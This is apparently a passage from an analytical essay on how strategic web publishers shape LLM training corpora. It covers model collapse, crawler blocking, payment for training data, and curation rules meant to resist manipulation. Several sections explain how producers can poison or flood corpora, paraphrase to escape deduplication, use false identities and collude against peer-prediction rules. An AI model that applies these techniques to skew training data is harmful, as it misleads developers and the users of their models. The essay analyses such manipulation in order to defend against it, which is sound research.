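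Other producers may copy a claim because the model already repeats it, as the students in the ranking contest imitated the winners. Suppose the strategic share is 5% plus half of *p*. The equilibrium is then 0.05/(1 − 0.5), or 10%, so imitation doubles the original producer's influence. These examples, like the flooding contest, assume that a producer's influence equals its share of the text.

### Model collapse and rare text

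In Hardt's calculation, a model that trains only on its own output doesn't change, because it copies its data perfectly. Real models lose some information. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, described how successive models first lose the rare parts of the original data and later produce output with little variety. They fine-tuned a small Meta model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Performance fell over the generations, but only slightly when each round included a random 10% of the original data. They attribute collapse to finite samples, models that cannot represent the data exactly, and imperfect training methods, all of which Hardt's calculation leaves out.

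Finite samples are the easiest of these to analyse. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) points out that if a word makes up a fraction *p* of the text, the chance that *M* generated tokens don't include it is (1 − *p*)ᴹ. A word that occurs once in a million tokens has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a million, but only a 0.005% chance with ten million. Its expected frequency stays the same from round to round, since it is sometimes overrepresented too. But if it disappears and no outside text contains it, it can't return. A developer trains one series of models, not thousands, so the stable average is little comfort, as *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also argues.

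Chance losses should favour producers who publish more text. One reviewer's page about an unusual valve can drop out of the retraining loop by accident, but a firm's thousands of pages about its own pumps will not. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) adds that the lost text can be the content of cultural, linguistic or demographic groups that were already underrepresented.

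Riis studies simple models that predict each word from the few words before it, and proves that if people publish whatever these models generate, the public record eventually contains only structure that such models can capture. Richer structure can survive if publication rewards quality or correctness. This result assumes that text must actually meet that standard, whereas authors can satisfy quality classifiers by changing their style.

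Keeping old text prevents much of this loss. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse does not occur when synthetic data accumulate alongside real data instead of replacing them. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves a version of this under standard statistical assumptions, even as the share of real data falls towards zero, but also constructs artificial cases in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast. In the present game, however, the old text that protects rare subjects also preserves old errors and old campaigns, which is why 77% of the original error remained in the table above.

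Experiments with several models suggest that fresh text may delay drift without stopping it. Liu and Han had eight open models with 1 to 3 billion parameters write a shared pool of 2,100 texts, then fine-tuned each original model on the pool, and repeated this for five generations. When all eight contributed equally, common words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words, although no model began to repeat itself. In single runs, making a quarter of the pool human text delayed the drift by about 0.7 generations relative to a comparable run without any, and making half of it human text delayed the drift by 1.7 generations, but the models still drifted in the same direction. One likely reason is that each model adds its own errors when it generates text, which a fixed share of fresh text does not prevent. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) proves a similar result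 for diffusion models.

Liu and Han also had one model, Phi-2, write 90% of the pool. The other models ended up farther from Phi-2's text than when all models contributed equally, and their drift slowed by about 2.5 generations. Supplying most of the machine-written text did not make the other models write more like Phi-2. The experiment did not track particular claims, which might spread differently.

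A developer may not notice that its corpus has become unrepresentative. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn from a limited sample while both the sample and the wider population react to them. In the worst case, the sample seems to confirm the predictions while the population contradicts them. On the web, pages that copy a model's answer could make that answer look well supported, even if most people who know the subject disagree and have published nothing.

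### Feedback through readers and writers

Readers influence the next corpus when they choose which outputs to post, and models may also change readers' tastes. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) represent this as a loop in which users pick their favourite among several outputs, the developer trains the next model on their choices, and their preferences drift towards what that model produces.

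If the developer trains only on the chosen outputs, any output with a large enough early lead eventually replaces all the others. For example, if each round of choices improves one claim's odds against a rival by 10%, even odds become 117 to 1 after 50 rounds. But if the developer mixes in enough fixed reference data, Wei and colleagues prove that repeated retraining always reaches the same equilibrium, wherever it starts. Gwern's suspicion that early text matters most would be right only in the first case.

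Producers could also manipulate which model outputs are chosen for retraining. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) considers a platform that employs users to make misleading choices on a competitor's site, so that the competitor's model drifts away from what its real users want.

People may also stop writing their own text. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) model pairs of people who share the benefits of a joint task. Each person can do the work, do nothing, or use AI, which takes less effort but gets worse as more people use it. In one example, the effort is 2 for human work and 1.5 for AI work. A human contribution is worth 2.25 to both partners, while the value of an AI contribution falls to 1.25 if everyone uses AI.

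Without AI, everyone works and gets 2.25 + 2.25 − 2 = 2.5. With AI, people switch until half of them use it. An AI contribution is then worth 1.75, so the saving in effort exactly offsets the loss in quality, and everyone gets 2.25 on average. Everyone is worse off even though each person had a good reason to switch, much like the two pump makers who both flooded the corpus.

Baumann and colleagues prove that AI always lowers welfare when people would have done the task without it and some still do it by hand in the long run. For tasks that nobody would otherwise do, AI raises welfare in their model even if its quality declines. The theorem assumes that AI gets worse as more people use it, which the results on accumulated data call into question. It also assumes that AI work is never better than human work, which is no longer true of many tasks.

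## Withholding, licensing and payment for text

A producer with a finished page can share it with developers for free, block their crawlers, or try to sell it. Sharing brings the producer a benefit *v* from influencing future models and a loss *ℓ*, mostly from readers who get their answer from a model and never visit the site. A producer with no buyer shares if *v* exceeds *ℓ* and otherwise blocks. A pump maker gains when models have information about its pumps and loses little when a customer skips its website, so it shares. A magazine that tests pumps and earns its money from advertising gains little from influencing models and loses much when readers skip its site.

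If producers reason this way, those who want payment or control will withdraw their text from open corpora, while those who want influence will leave theirs in. This is an inference from the game. Measurements of who blocks crawlers can test the prediction about what text remains, but they are weak evidence of producers' motives.

### Who has left

Restrictions rose quickly after OpenAI announced GPTBot in 2023. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind three open training corpora. Sites that fully excluded at least one major AI or archive crawler supplied about 1% of the corpora's tokens in mid-2023 and 5% to 7% by April 2024. Among the largest sources, the share rose in a year from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, and among the news sites in that group it rose from 3% to nearly 45%. Longpre and colleagues expected crawlers that obey the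 restrictions to collect relatively less news and forum text and relatively more text from organisations and online shops. The selection argument predicts the same shift, because shops and organisations usually have something to promote.

The latest figures count sites instead of tokens, so they can't extend that series. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) checked the 10,000 most popular sites on 25 November 2026 and could read robots.txt on 6,368 of them. Of these, 16.8% blocked GPTBot and 17.8% blocked Common Crawl's crawler. AnswerIndex first published figures of about 25% and 26% because it had counted 715 sites that denied access to the file as blocking all crawlers. Under the robots.txt standard, a crawler may treat such a site as having no restrictions. *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, by the web-scraping company Zyte, gave a much higher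 figure for top sites in September, so the percentage depends heavily on what counts as blocking.

Only 6.7% of the sites blocked OpenAI's search crawler, which can at least send them visitors. Of the 10,000 sites, 11.3% published an llms.txt file, which makes a site easier for language models to read. Many owners evidently want AI systems to find their text.

The closest test of the argument, *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025), compares 3,369 news sites that a ratings organisation considers reputable with 710 that it considers sources of misinformation. Among those with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites excluded at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The rate for reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023.

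More than half of the reputable sites excluded GPTBot, but fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites did. If GPTBot obeyed every robots.txt file, misinformation sites would make up at least 27% of the working sites in the sample that it could crawl, instead of 17%. That is a large shift, but the sample is not a cross-section of the web, and the count of sites doesn't reflect how much each one publishes.

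So the composition changes in the predicted direction, but it is less clear that the misinformation sites stay because they want to influence models. About a quarter had no robots.txt file, which looks more like inattention. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also point out that the reputable sites tend to be more popular, and popular sites have more staff to manage access.

### robots.txt, paid crawling and licences in late 2026

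Compliance with a robots.txt file is voluntary. Companies that say they respect it mostly do, but some AI agents don't treat it as binding. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* that the agent that fetches pages for ChatGPT users reaches sites that have disallowed it. This affects retrieval rather than training.

Some publishers now exclude every bot they have not approved. Dow Jones, which owns The Wall Street Journal, switched to this policy in May 2026 (Deck, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*). Its list of more than 60 approved bots includes three from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth over $250 million with Dow Jones's parent company, News Corp. About 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites exclude bots by default. These publishers block bots partly to open negotiations.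 A Dow Jones executive described the policy as a signal that outsiders must negotiate for access.

Network companies can enforce a site's refusal to be crawled. Cloudflare, which sits between a large share of websites and their visitors, changed its default settings on 15 September 2026. It now blocks training crawlers and AI agents on pages that carry advertisements, both for new sites and for existing free customers who had not chosen their own settings, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*. Search crawlers are still allowed unless they also collect training data, according to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*. The default therefore withholds pages funded by advertising from AI training unless the owner changes the settings in a control panel. A government that pays for articles doesn't need to run advertisements, so its pages can stay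 open under the default.

Payment systems are at an early stage. In 2025, Cloudflare introduced Pay Per Crawl, which let sites charge for each visit. It has since replaced this with Pay Per Use, in which AI companies report when they use a publisher's content, and Cloudflare bills them and pays the publisher (Cloudflare, *Pay Per Use*, 2026). Because AI companies' bills depend on the use they report, they have a reason to underreport it. It is also far easier to count citations in answers than to measure one page's effect on a model's parameters, so payment by use probably suits retrieval better than training. *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (Southern, 2026) describes a separate service that charges AI agents for each request, which Cloudflare is testing with selected customers.

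Really Simple Licensing, or RSL, lets a site state its licensing terms in a form that crawlers can read. Version 1.0 came out on 10 December 2025 and covers attribution, payment per crawl and payment per inference (each time a model produces output), according to Creative Commons (2025). Few large publishers seem to use it. IPTC's *RSL — License* lists two out of 502 that do, the German newspaper Bild and The Guardian.

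### Sharing with a competitor

Several formal models address what payment would persuade people to share. Each involves a single platform or buyer, and none describes a web crawl. *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) models a game between a platform that runs a generative AI system and the creators whose work it hosts. The platform first announces the fraction *ρ* of its AI revenue that it will pay creators. Each creator then chooses how good to make their work and how much of it to share with the AI. The quality of the AI's output is *α* times the total quality that creators share. Users divide their attention among the creators and the AI in proportion to quality, as in the flooding contest.

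Sharing strengthens a competitor, but most of the attention that the competitor gains comes from other creators. A small creator therefore bears little of the damage and still collects payment. For given levels of quality, Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that creator *i* should share everything if

*ρ* > *xᵢ* / (*X* + *αS*),

where *xᵢ* is the creator's own quality, *X* is the total quality of all creators and *S* is the quality that the others share. Below that threshold, the creator should share nothing.

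Suppose one creator has a quality of 10, nine have a quality of 1, and *α* is 0.5. When all the others share, the large creator shares only if more than 43% of AI revenue goes to creators, while the threshold for a small creator is about 4%. If *ρ*, the portion of AI revenue that goes to creators, is 10%, the nine small creators share and the large one withholds. This is consistent with large news publishers blocking more than small sites, though the model omits the publishers' legal resources and their hopes of a better contract.

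Suppose that all ten have the same quality and *ρ* is 12%. Each earns more by sharing, whatever the others do, because *ρ* is above the threshold, which is 10% when nobody shares and falls as others join. But when all ten share, each earns only 71% of what they would earn if all withheld. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between the two pump makers who both flooded the corpus.

Keinan and Ben-Porat call an outcome in which everyone shares voluntarily a full-sharing equilibrium. One always exists if the platform gives all its AI revenue to creators. With many creators and a standard family of cost functions, even a small fraction is enough. However, a platform that shares a smaller fraction gets worse material, because creators with equal costs produce less in total. In simulations, a more capable AI system lowered the fraction needed for full sharing but raised the fraction most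 profitable for the platform.

The model assumes that the platform respects a refusal and can measure the quality of what each creator shares. It also assumes that creators care only about attention and money. A creator who values influence would share for less, perhaps for nothing, so a low *ρ* should again select for people with something to promote.

### The curse of precision

Property rights would give creators something to sell, but *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single powerful buyer will still pay them too little. In its model, an AI firm offers each creator a price per unit of effort, creators choose how much effort to put in, and the firm combines their work to estimate the best answer to a question. Each creator's work contains individual errors, which shrink with effort, and an error shared by many creators, such as a fashion or a prejudice.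 Innovators' work has almost none of the shared error, while imitators' work has a lot.

If an innovator's effort *h* adds *h* to the model's precision and costs *h*²/2, the socially optimal effort is *h* = 1. At a price *p* the innovator supplies *h* = *p*, so the firm earns *p* − *p*² and chooses *p* = 1/2, which halves the effort. When there are many imitators, the value of their extra effort is inversely proportional to the square of the effort already made, so halving it would lose the firm more than it saved. Their effort falls only to about 79% of the optimum. Dai and colleagues call this difference the originality penalty. The term refers to how much further innovators' effort falls short of the optimum, and does not imply that they get a lower price than imitators.

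Over time, the problem can feed on itself. Imitators rely more on AI as it improves, so their common error grows with the precision *K* of the current model. If all the innovators leave, then even an unlimited supply of imitators' text cannot raise precision above the solution of

*K* = 1 / (*β*²(*σ*² + *λK*)),

where *β* is the imitators' exposure to the common error, *σ*² its ordinary variance, and *λ* the strength of the feedback from the model. With *β* and *σ*² both equal to 1, the limit is 1 without feedback, 1/2 when *λ* is 2, and 1/3 when *λ* is 6. The "curse of precision" is that a better model makes the text it will later need less informative. The cause differs from that of model collapse, since the firm keeps buying new text from people.

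In the model, scarcity doesn't bring the innovators back by raising the price, because the firm pays everyone the same price. When imitators' text is worth almost nothing to the firm, that price can't exceed the innovators' share of all creators. If one creator in ten is an innovator, the price is at most 0.1, although a unit of an innovator's effort adds 1 to precision.

This result depends heavily on the single price, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that innovators would not leave if the firm could pay them separately. News Corp negotiated its own price, so the largest publishers may avoid this problem, but an individual expert with a website probably cannot. The model also assumes that the firm considers only immediate profit. A developer that expected to need original text for years would have a reason to pay more for it now.

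The proposed remedy is an intermediary that bargains for all creators, as music rights organisations do. It pays the full marginal value of effort and then uses fixed payments to divide the gains. In the innovator example, a price of 1 raises effort to 1, but the firm then pays out everything it earns. Assuming equal bargaining power and no running costs, the innovator pays the firm a fixed fee of 1/4, which leaves each with 1/4. Without the intermediary, the firm also gets 1/4 but the innovator gets only 1/8, so the arrangement benefits the innovator and leaves the firm no worse off.

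Dai and colleagues prove that such a scheme gives everyone the right incentives and leaves nobody worse off than if they hadn't taken part, provided that the market creates some surplus. The proof assumes that the intermediary fully knows each creator's originality, effort and alternatives. Nobody knows this about creators on the web, and creators who knew the formula would have a strong incentive to appear original. In the United States, the intermediary would probably also need an exemption from antitrust law.

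### Creators who live on training payments

Payment can also help AI take over a creator's sales. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) model a platform, such as a stock photography site, with two creators of different quality. The platform sets one price for the creators' work and another for AI output. The creators then decide whether to stay or to leave and take their training data with them. If the platform pays for training data, they also decide whether to contribute theirs. Finally, consumers choose what to buy.

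If creators are not paid for their data, the platform has to hold down the price of their work so that the weaker creator sells enough to stay. If they are paid, a share of the AI revenue is enough to keep the weaker creator, so the platform can raise that price and steer customers to the AI. The table applies Luo and colleagues' formulas to invented numbers. The creators' qualities are 0.6 and 0.4, they receive half of any revenue they share in, staying costs them 0.0375 times their quality, and the AI is worthless without their data.

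| | No payment for training data | Payment for training data |
|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' work | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Price of AI output | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Customers of the weaker creator | 10% | 0% |
| Customers of the stronger creator | 30% | 5% |
| Customers of the AI | 60% | 95% |
| Weaker creator's profit | 0 | 0.10 |
| Stronger creator's profit | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Platform's profit | 0.36 | 0.25 |

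Both creators earn more, although one has no customers left and the other has few. The AI is no better or cheaper than before. Consumers as a group are worse off, because the creators' work costs more and the platform charges AI users the full amount that the AI's output is worth to them. Luo and colleagues find that if prompting the AI takes enough effort, some demand for the creators' work returns.

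This result depends on the platform setting creators' prices and on departing creators being able to withdraw their data. A developer training on the open web doesn't set creators' prices, and it can keep its old crawls. A paid writer doesn't need readers, and this part of the result is the most likely to apply to the open web. If licenses paid well, some people might write only for models, with no human readers to notice their mistakes.

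### Copies that earn money

People can also exploit a payment rule. The Shapley value, the average contribution that Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz used to decide which authors to show, seems a fair way to divide money among suppliers of data, but suppliers can game it simply by copying data, which costs almost nothing.

Suppose sellers A and B hold identical pump reviews and seller C holds repair guides. The reviews add 60 to a model's value and the guides add 40, while a second copy of either adds nothing. Whichever of A and B arrives first contributes 60, so each gets 30 on average, and C gets 40. If A submits the same reviews again under another name, three apparent sellers share the 60 and receive 20 each, so A's total rises from 30 to 40 and B's falls to 20. With five identities, A would collect 50. A's gain comes entirely from B, who holds the same data. C could gain nothing by copying,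 since no other seller has the guides and C's own copies would divide the same 40.

In *A Marketplace for Data* (2019), Anish Agarwal, Munther Dahleh and Tuhin Sarkar proposed reducing each Shapley payment according to how closely the seller's data resemble everyone else's:

payment = Shapley value × exp(−*λ* × total similarity to other datasets).

Let similarity be 1 for identical data and 0 for unrelated data, and let *λ* be ln 2, so each additional identical dataset halves the payment. The table shows what happens when A submits a copy.

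| | Shapley, no copy | Shapley, one copy | Robust rule, no copy | Robust rule, one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, in total | 30 | 40 | 15 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Not paid out | 0 | 0 | 30 | 45 |

Copying now costs A money. But A and B each get only half of their Shapley value even when both are honest, and two laboratories that independently confirm a result would face the same penalty. Sabotage also becomes cheaper, because A can make B lose 10 by giving up 5, which might appeal to a rival pump maker. The rule also needs a similarity measure that detects reworded copies. Producers already rewrite pages to escape deduplication, and a payment would give them another reason to do so.

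Shapley values are also hard to calculate for a whole corpus. An exact calculation requires the value of a model trained on every combination of sellers' data, which means eight combinations for three sellers and over a million for twenty. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* therefore describes the method as practical only for dividing revenue among a few major suppliers. Estimates that need less computation exist, but researchers dispute how well they work for large generative models.

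### Paying sources that agree

A developer often can't check whether a page is true, but it can compare the page with others. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser developed this idea in 2005 as peer prediction, which pays a person according to how well their report predicts someone else's. In a simplified version, two reviewers independently test the same pump and each receive 1 if their verdicts match. Suppose half of all pumps are good and each test is right 80% of the time. Two honest reviewers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If one of them reports the opposite of each test result, they agree only 32% of the time. Each reviewer therefore does best by reporting honestly if the other does, and nobody has to know which pumps are good.

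However, calling every pump "good" is also an equilibrium. Reviewers who agree to do this always match, so they earn 1 instead of 0.68 and don't have to test the pumps. In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh introduced a refinement that subtracts from the payment the rate at which the two reviewers' verdicts match on different pumps. Honest reviewers then earn 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18, and those who always write "good" earn 1 − 1 = 0.

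Colluders can beat this version too. If they share a list that randomly labels half of the pumps good, they always match on the same pump and match half the time on different ones, so they earn 0.5. The guarantee of honesty assumes that reviewers can't coordinate in secret, but on the web, a single owner of ten sites can coordinate them without anyone else's agreement.

Agreement can also arise without collusion. Two people who ask the same language model about a pump will probably give more similar verdicts than two people who each test one. A developer who paid for agreement would then reward the shared error that Dai and colleagues worry about.

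### Payment for machine-written text

Shutterstock, a stock photography company, pays contributors a share of its data-licensing revenue in proportion to how much they have supplied. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* points out that without a reliable way to detect AI output, paying by volume encourages people to submit more AI-generated work. Payments meant to support human work can then increase the share of AI output in the data.

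Dai and colleagues' model contains a similar effect, because it assumes that imitators respond more strongly than innovators to higher prices. If there were equally many of each, and doubling the price quadrupled the number of imitators but raised the number of innovators by only 40%, the imitators' share would rise from 50% to 74%. Nobody has measured whether the assumption holds for web text.

*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* examines whether better-targeted payments can avoid the problem. In its model, the platform first announces a payment for each kind of content. Each creator then writes about their own interest at a cost *c*, takes a random item from a free generator, or leaves. An item earns more when few others compete for the same readers. The platform can't tell which items are machine-made. Ideally, it would get a mix of content that matches readers' tastes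 without paying any compensation.

The mix of content cannot match readers' tastes if the generator is imperfect. If it did, every item would earn the same, and nobody would pay *c* to write what they could generate for free. Everyone would use the generator, and the mix would become whatever it produces. For example, if readers want 80% mainstream and 20% niche content but the generator produces 90% and 10%, there would be half as much niche content as readers want.

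Payments can help, but they can't restore the original handwritten mix. For every kind of content to be worth writing by hand, each kind would have to earn at least *c* more than the generator's average item. But the platform pays the same for the generator's items, and an average can't be lower than every amount in it. So whatever the platform pays, some kinds of content will come only from the generator.

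In the example, a payment of about 1.1*c* for each niche item would restore the 80–20 split. All of the mainstream creators and nearly half of the niche ones would still use AI, so 89% of the content would be machine-made. The paper's more hopeful finding is that a payment scheme can bring back some valuable handwritten work and raise the platform's profit without any AI detector. For a developer, bringing back that work depends on knowing which subjects its corpus lacks, since a payment for everything would go mostly to the generator's users.

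## Curation and weighting rules that resist manipulation

A developer can also respond to strategic producers by changing how it selects and weights their text. Each candidate rule limits some kinds of manipulation but gives producers a reason to try others, and it makes the developer lose some useful text. Nobody seems to have tested any of these rules on a real corpus whose producers could respond.

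### Medians and means

Suppose five sources rate a pump's durability at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, and a developer wants to combine the ratings into one number. The mean is 0.44 and the median is 0.4. If the last source wants the estimate as close as possible to its own 0.8, it can report 1 instead, which raises the mean to 0.48. It can't raise the median by exaggerating, because its rating is already above the median.

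The median is therefore strategyproof. Hossain and Shah recount the economist Hervé Moulin's result that the only strategyproof rules that treat all sources alike are generalised medians. These take the median of the reports together with some numbers fixed in advance. If those numbers are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the answer in the example is again 0.4. The mean is also 0.4 if all five sources exaggerate as much as they can, because the three lowest report 0 and the two highest report 1.

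Ofer Dekel, Felix Fischer and Ariel Procaccia extended the idea to fitting lines. They proved that minimising the sum of the absolute errors is strategyproof, whereas ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared errors, is not. However, in the worst case, any strategyproof method has at least twice the squared error of least squares on honest data, and for the absolute-error method the ratio grows in proportion to the number of sources. In the pump example, the total squared error rises only slightly, from 0.212 to 0.22.

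All these proofs assume that the developer knows which sources are separate. That assumption could fail if the last source set up extra review sites under other names.

| Extra sites | Median if all its sites report 0.8 | Mean if all its sites report 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.71 |

With four added copies, the source has a majority of the reports and gets exactly the estimate it wants. Under the mean, it would need eight. The median resists exaggeration completely, but an owner who controls more than half of the reports can set it to any value.

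*Safe Voting* (2020) describes a more cautious median for groups that suspect some voters are fake. It starts from a status quo, which here is the developer's existing estimate. If the median is above the status quo, the rule discards a fixed fraction of the highest votes and takes the median again. If the new median is no longer above the status quo, the estimate stays the same. With a status quo of 0.4 and nine reports, five of them from the same owner, discarding the top four leaves the estimate at 0.4. But if all the sources were honest and the status quo was 0.2, discarding the top two of five reports would give 0.3 instead of 0.4. The rule protects against false identities by discarding the reports that differ most from the developer's existing estimate.

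Pretraining works more like a mean than a median. For each token, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If *n* similar passages occur in the corpus and *nᵧ* of them continue with the word *y*, the total loss is lowest when the model gives *y* a probability of *nᵧ*/*n*. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, use a slightly richer model of a large, well-trained network:

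P(*y* | *x*) = (total similarity to *x* of the training passages that continue with *y*) / (total similarity to *x* of all training passages).

This is a weighted mean in which each passage counts as 1 for the continuation it contains and 0 for all others. It averages probabilities, not ratings. If four pages call a pump fragile and one calls it sturdy, "sturdy" gets a probability of 20%. If the fifth page's author adds four reworded copies, "sturdy" rises to 5/9, or 56%. A majority rule would have given 0% and then 100%. A producer therefore gains some influence from its first page, and can gain more only by publishing more pages or pages closer to the questions people ask. A developer who wants the protection of a median has to apply it before training, for example to ratings that several judges give the same document.

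### Caps and the cost of a false identity

The simplest limit on flooding is a cap on the number of documents from one source. The producer's best response is to open more sources. If the cap is *m* documents and each new source costs *F*, every document beyond the first *m* costs *c* + *F*/*m* instead of *c*. The table applies this to the earlier flooding contest, with influence worth 10,000, a cost of 1 per document, 400 existing documents and a cap of 10.

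| Cost of an identity | Documents the producer adds | Producer's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,600 | 80% |
| 10 | about 1,010 | 72% |
| 30 | 600 | 60% |
| 150 | 100 | 20% |
| 240 | 10 | 2% |

If identities are free, the cap changes nothing. If each costs 240, a second identity isn't worthwhile, and the producer publishes only the ten documents the cap allows. Because the cap's effect depends on the cost of an identity, a developer can gain as much by making new sites take longer to qualify for inclusion as by lowering the cap. The crawl already does this to a small extent by giving low priority to new sites with few links.

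A softer rule has the same weakness. Suppose that a source with *x* documents gets a total weight of √*x*. A site with 100 documents then has a weight of 10, but its owner could put each document on a separate site and get 100. In general, if *w*(*x*) is the weight of a source with *x* documents, splitting never pays only if

*w*(*a* + *b*) ≥ *w*(*a*) + *w*(*b*).

A rule that satisfies this inequality gives large sources at least their proportional weight. Any rule that gives them less therefore rewards sources for creating false identities, unless those identities cost something. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) reviews similar limits in other settings. For example, no rule for auctioning several items at once can both be proof against false names and guarantee an efficient outcome.

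Capping the number of pages each source can supply would hurt large honest sources the most. A cap of ten pages would remove nearly all of Wikipedia. If the developer counts by web domain, thousands of bloggers on one platform become a single source, and if it counts by author, it has to identify the authors. Of the rule-based filters that Xu and colleagues list, only the blocklist uses a page's address, and none limits how much text one owner can supply. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how a cap would affect a model.

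### Copies, paraphrases and clusters

Deduplication makes exact copies worthless, so a producer's best response is to paraphrase, which language models have made cheap. It also fails to remove the same message when it appears on many different pages. When Graf and colleagues added deduplication to their filters, just as many planted comments survived, probably because each comment was a small part of a different page.

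Deduplication can favour the wrong producer. If fifty sites reproduce an official medicine warning word for word, it counts once, while an advertiser's fifty paraphrases count fifty times. The developer also loses the evidence that fifty site owners thought the warning worth repeating.

A filter that grades groups of similar documents would deal with paraphrases better. Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026), in *TBDFILTERING*, designed one to save computation, not to resist manipulation. It works as follows:

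1. Convert each document into a list of numbers that represents its content, and arrange the documents in a tree of clusters by similarity.
2. Take a random sample from a cluster and have a language model grade it.
3. Keep the whole cluster if nearly all of the sample is good, and discard the whole cluster if nearly all of it is bad.
4. Otherwise split the cluster and repeat.

Models of 270 million to 4 billion parameters trained on 172 billion tokens chosen in this way did better on average across eight standard tasks than models trained on a random selection. A comparison with FineWeb-Edu's filter also favoured the clusters but was inconclusive, because different language models had done the grading.

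If a developer keeps or rejects whole clusters of similar documents, paraphrases would tend to fall into the same cluster and pass or fail together. A producer with twenty versions of a page would then have roughly one chance of getting in instead of twenty. Its best response would be to write pages that resemble good ones on the same subject. If the filter keeps clusters that are at least 90% good, 100 misleading pages can get in alongside 900 accurate ones. The filter also makes the developer lose good documents in clusters that are mostly bad, such as a careful answer in a poor forum.

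### Provenance and corroboration

A developer can weight a page by what it knows about the publisher as well as by the text. For example, it could give less weight to pages that disclose a government sponsor, as Clock Tower X's do. Graf and colleagues suggest doing the same for pages where anyone can post without an account.

Such weights shift manipulation to places the developer trusts. A producer whose own site counts for little has more reason to comment on a respected site, or to present its claims as independent reviews. Developers also usually set weights for whole groups of documents, because choosing billions of separate weights is impractical, and Xu and colleagues point out that a group weight cannot single out one document within the group. A low weight for pages with open comment forms would therefore penalize bloggers for what strangers might post. New authors, and authors in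 languages with few established publishers, would also start at a disadvantage.

Corroboration means relying on agreement between publishers instead of trust in any one of them. For datasets of captioned images, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that a developer could accept an image and its caption only if they appear together on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites. The researchers did not test the idea, and they consider any choice of which domains to trust "ad-hoc at best".

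Agreement between sites is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose an honest site is wrong about a pump's maximum pressure one time in ten. Three sites that make mistakes independently will all be wrong only one time in a thousand. If all three copied the figure from the same place, the chance is still one in ten. Sites that share an owner or rely on the same language model can also agree on something false, just as they can when they are paid for agreement.

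Corroboration also conflicts with deduplication, which removes repeated text. A developer can do both by counting how many independent sites a claim appears on before removing the copies, then giving the remaining copy more weight. But first-hand knowledge usually has only one source. A rule that required three sites would discard the only review of an unusual valve and most of the personal experience that Gwern urges people to publish. A fairer rule would require corroboration only for claims that benefit whoever makes them, but the developer would have to recognise such claims.

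### Secret and randomised filters

Randomness can remove the incentive to game a filter, which is usually modeled as having a passing score that authors know exactly. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which half of all applicants are qualified, and imitating them costs the others half the value of admission. Any fixed rule that admits the qualified also admits the imitators, so it is right half the time, as is rejecting everyone. If the evaluator instead admits everyone who looks qualified and half of those who don't, imitation raises an unqualified applicant's chance from 50% to 100%. That gain is worth no more than imitation costs, so nobody imitates, and 75% of the decisions are right.

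The general condition is that an applicant's chance of admission must not rise faster than the cost of changing:

*f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*) ≤ *c*(*x*, *y*),

where *f* is the chance of admission and the value of admission is 1. Braverman and Garg measure a rule's efficiency by its accuracy minus the effort that qualified applicants spend on gaming. They prove that, under mild conditions on costs, some rule that meets this condition is always the most efficient.

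In the earlier threshold example, the developer wants pages with a true score of at least 0.5, and each unit of score costs 4. A randomised filter could reject everything below 0.375, admit everything above 0.625, and raise the chance of admission steadily in between. If true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this filter makes the wrong decision on 6.25% of pages. The threshold of 0.75 made no mistakes, but producers of good pages spent an average of 0.125 on rewriting for every page in the pool. The efficiency is therefore about 0.94 for the randomised filter and 0.875 for the threshold.

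Randomisation helps authors who have never heard of the filter even more. It rejects about 6% of their good pages, while the threshold of 0.75 rejects half. It also helps when rewriting is very easy. At a cost of 1 per unit, no threshold could tell good pages from bad, but a filter that admits each page with a probability equal to its score is right 75% of the time.

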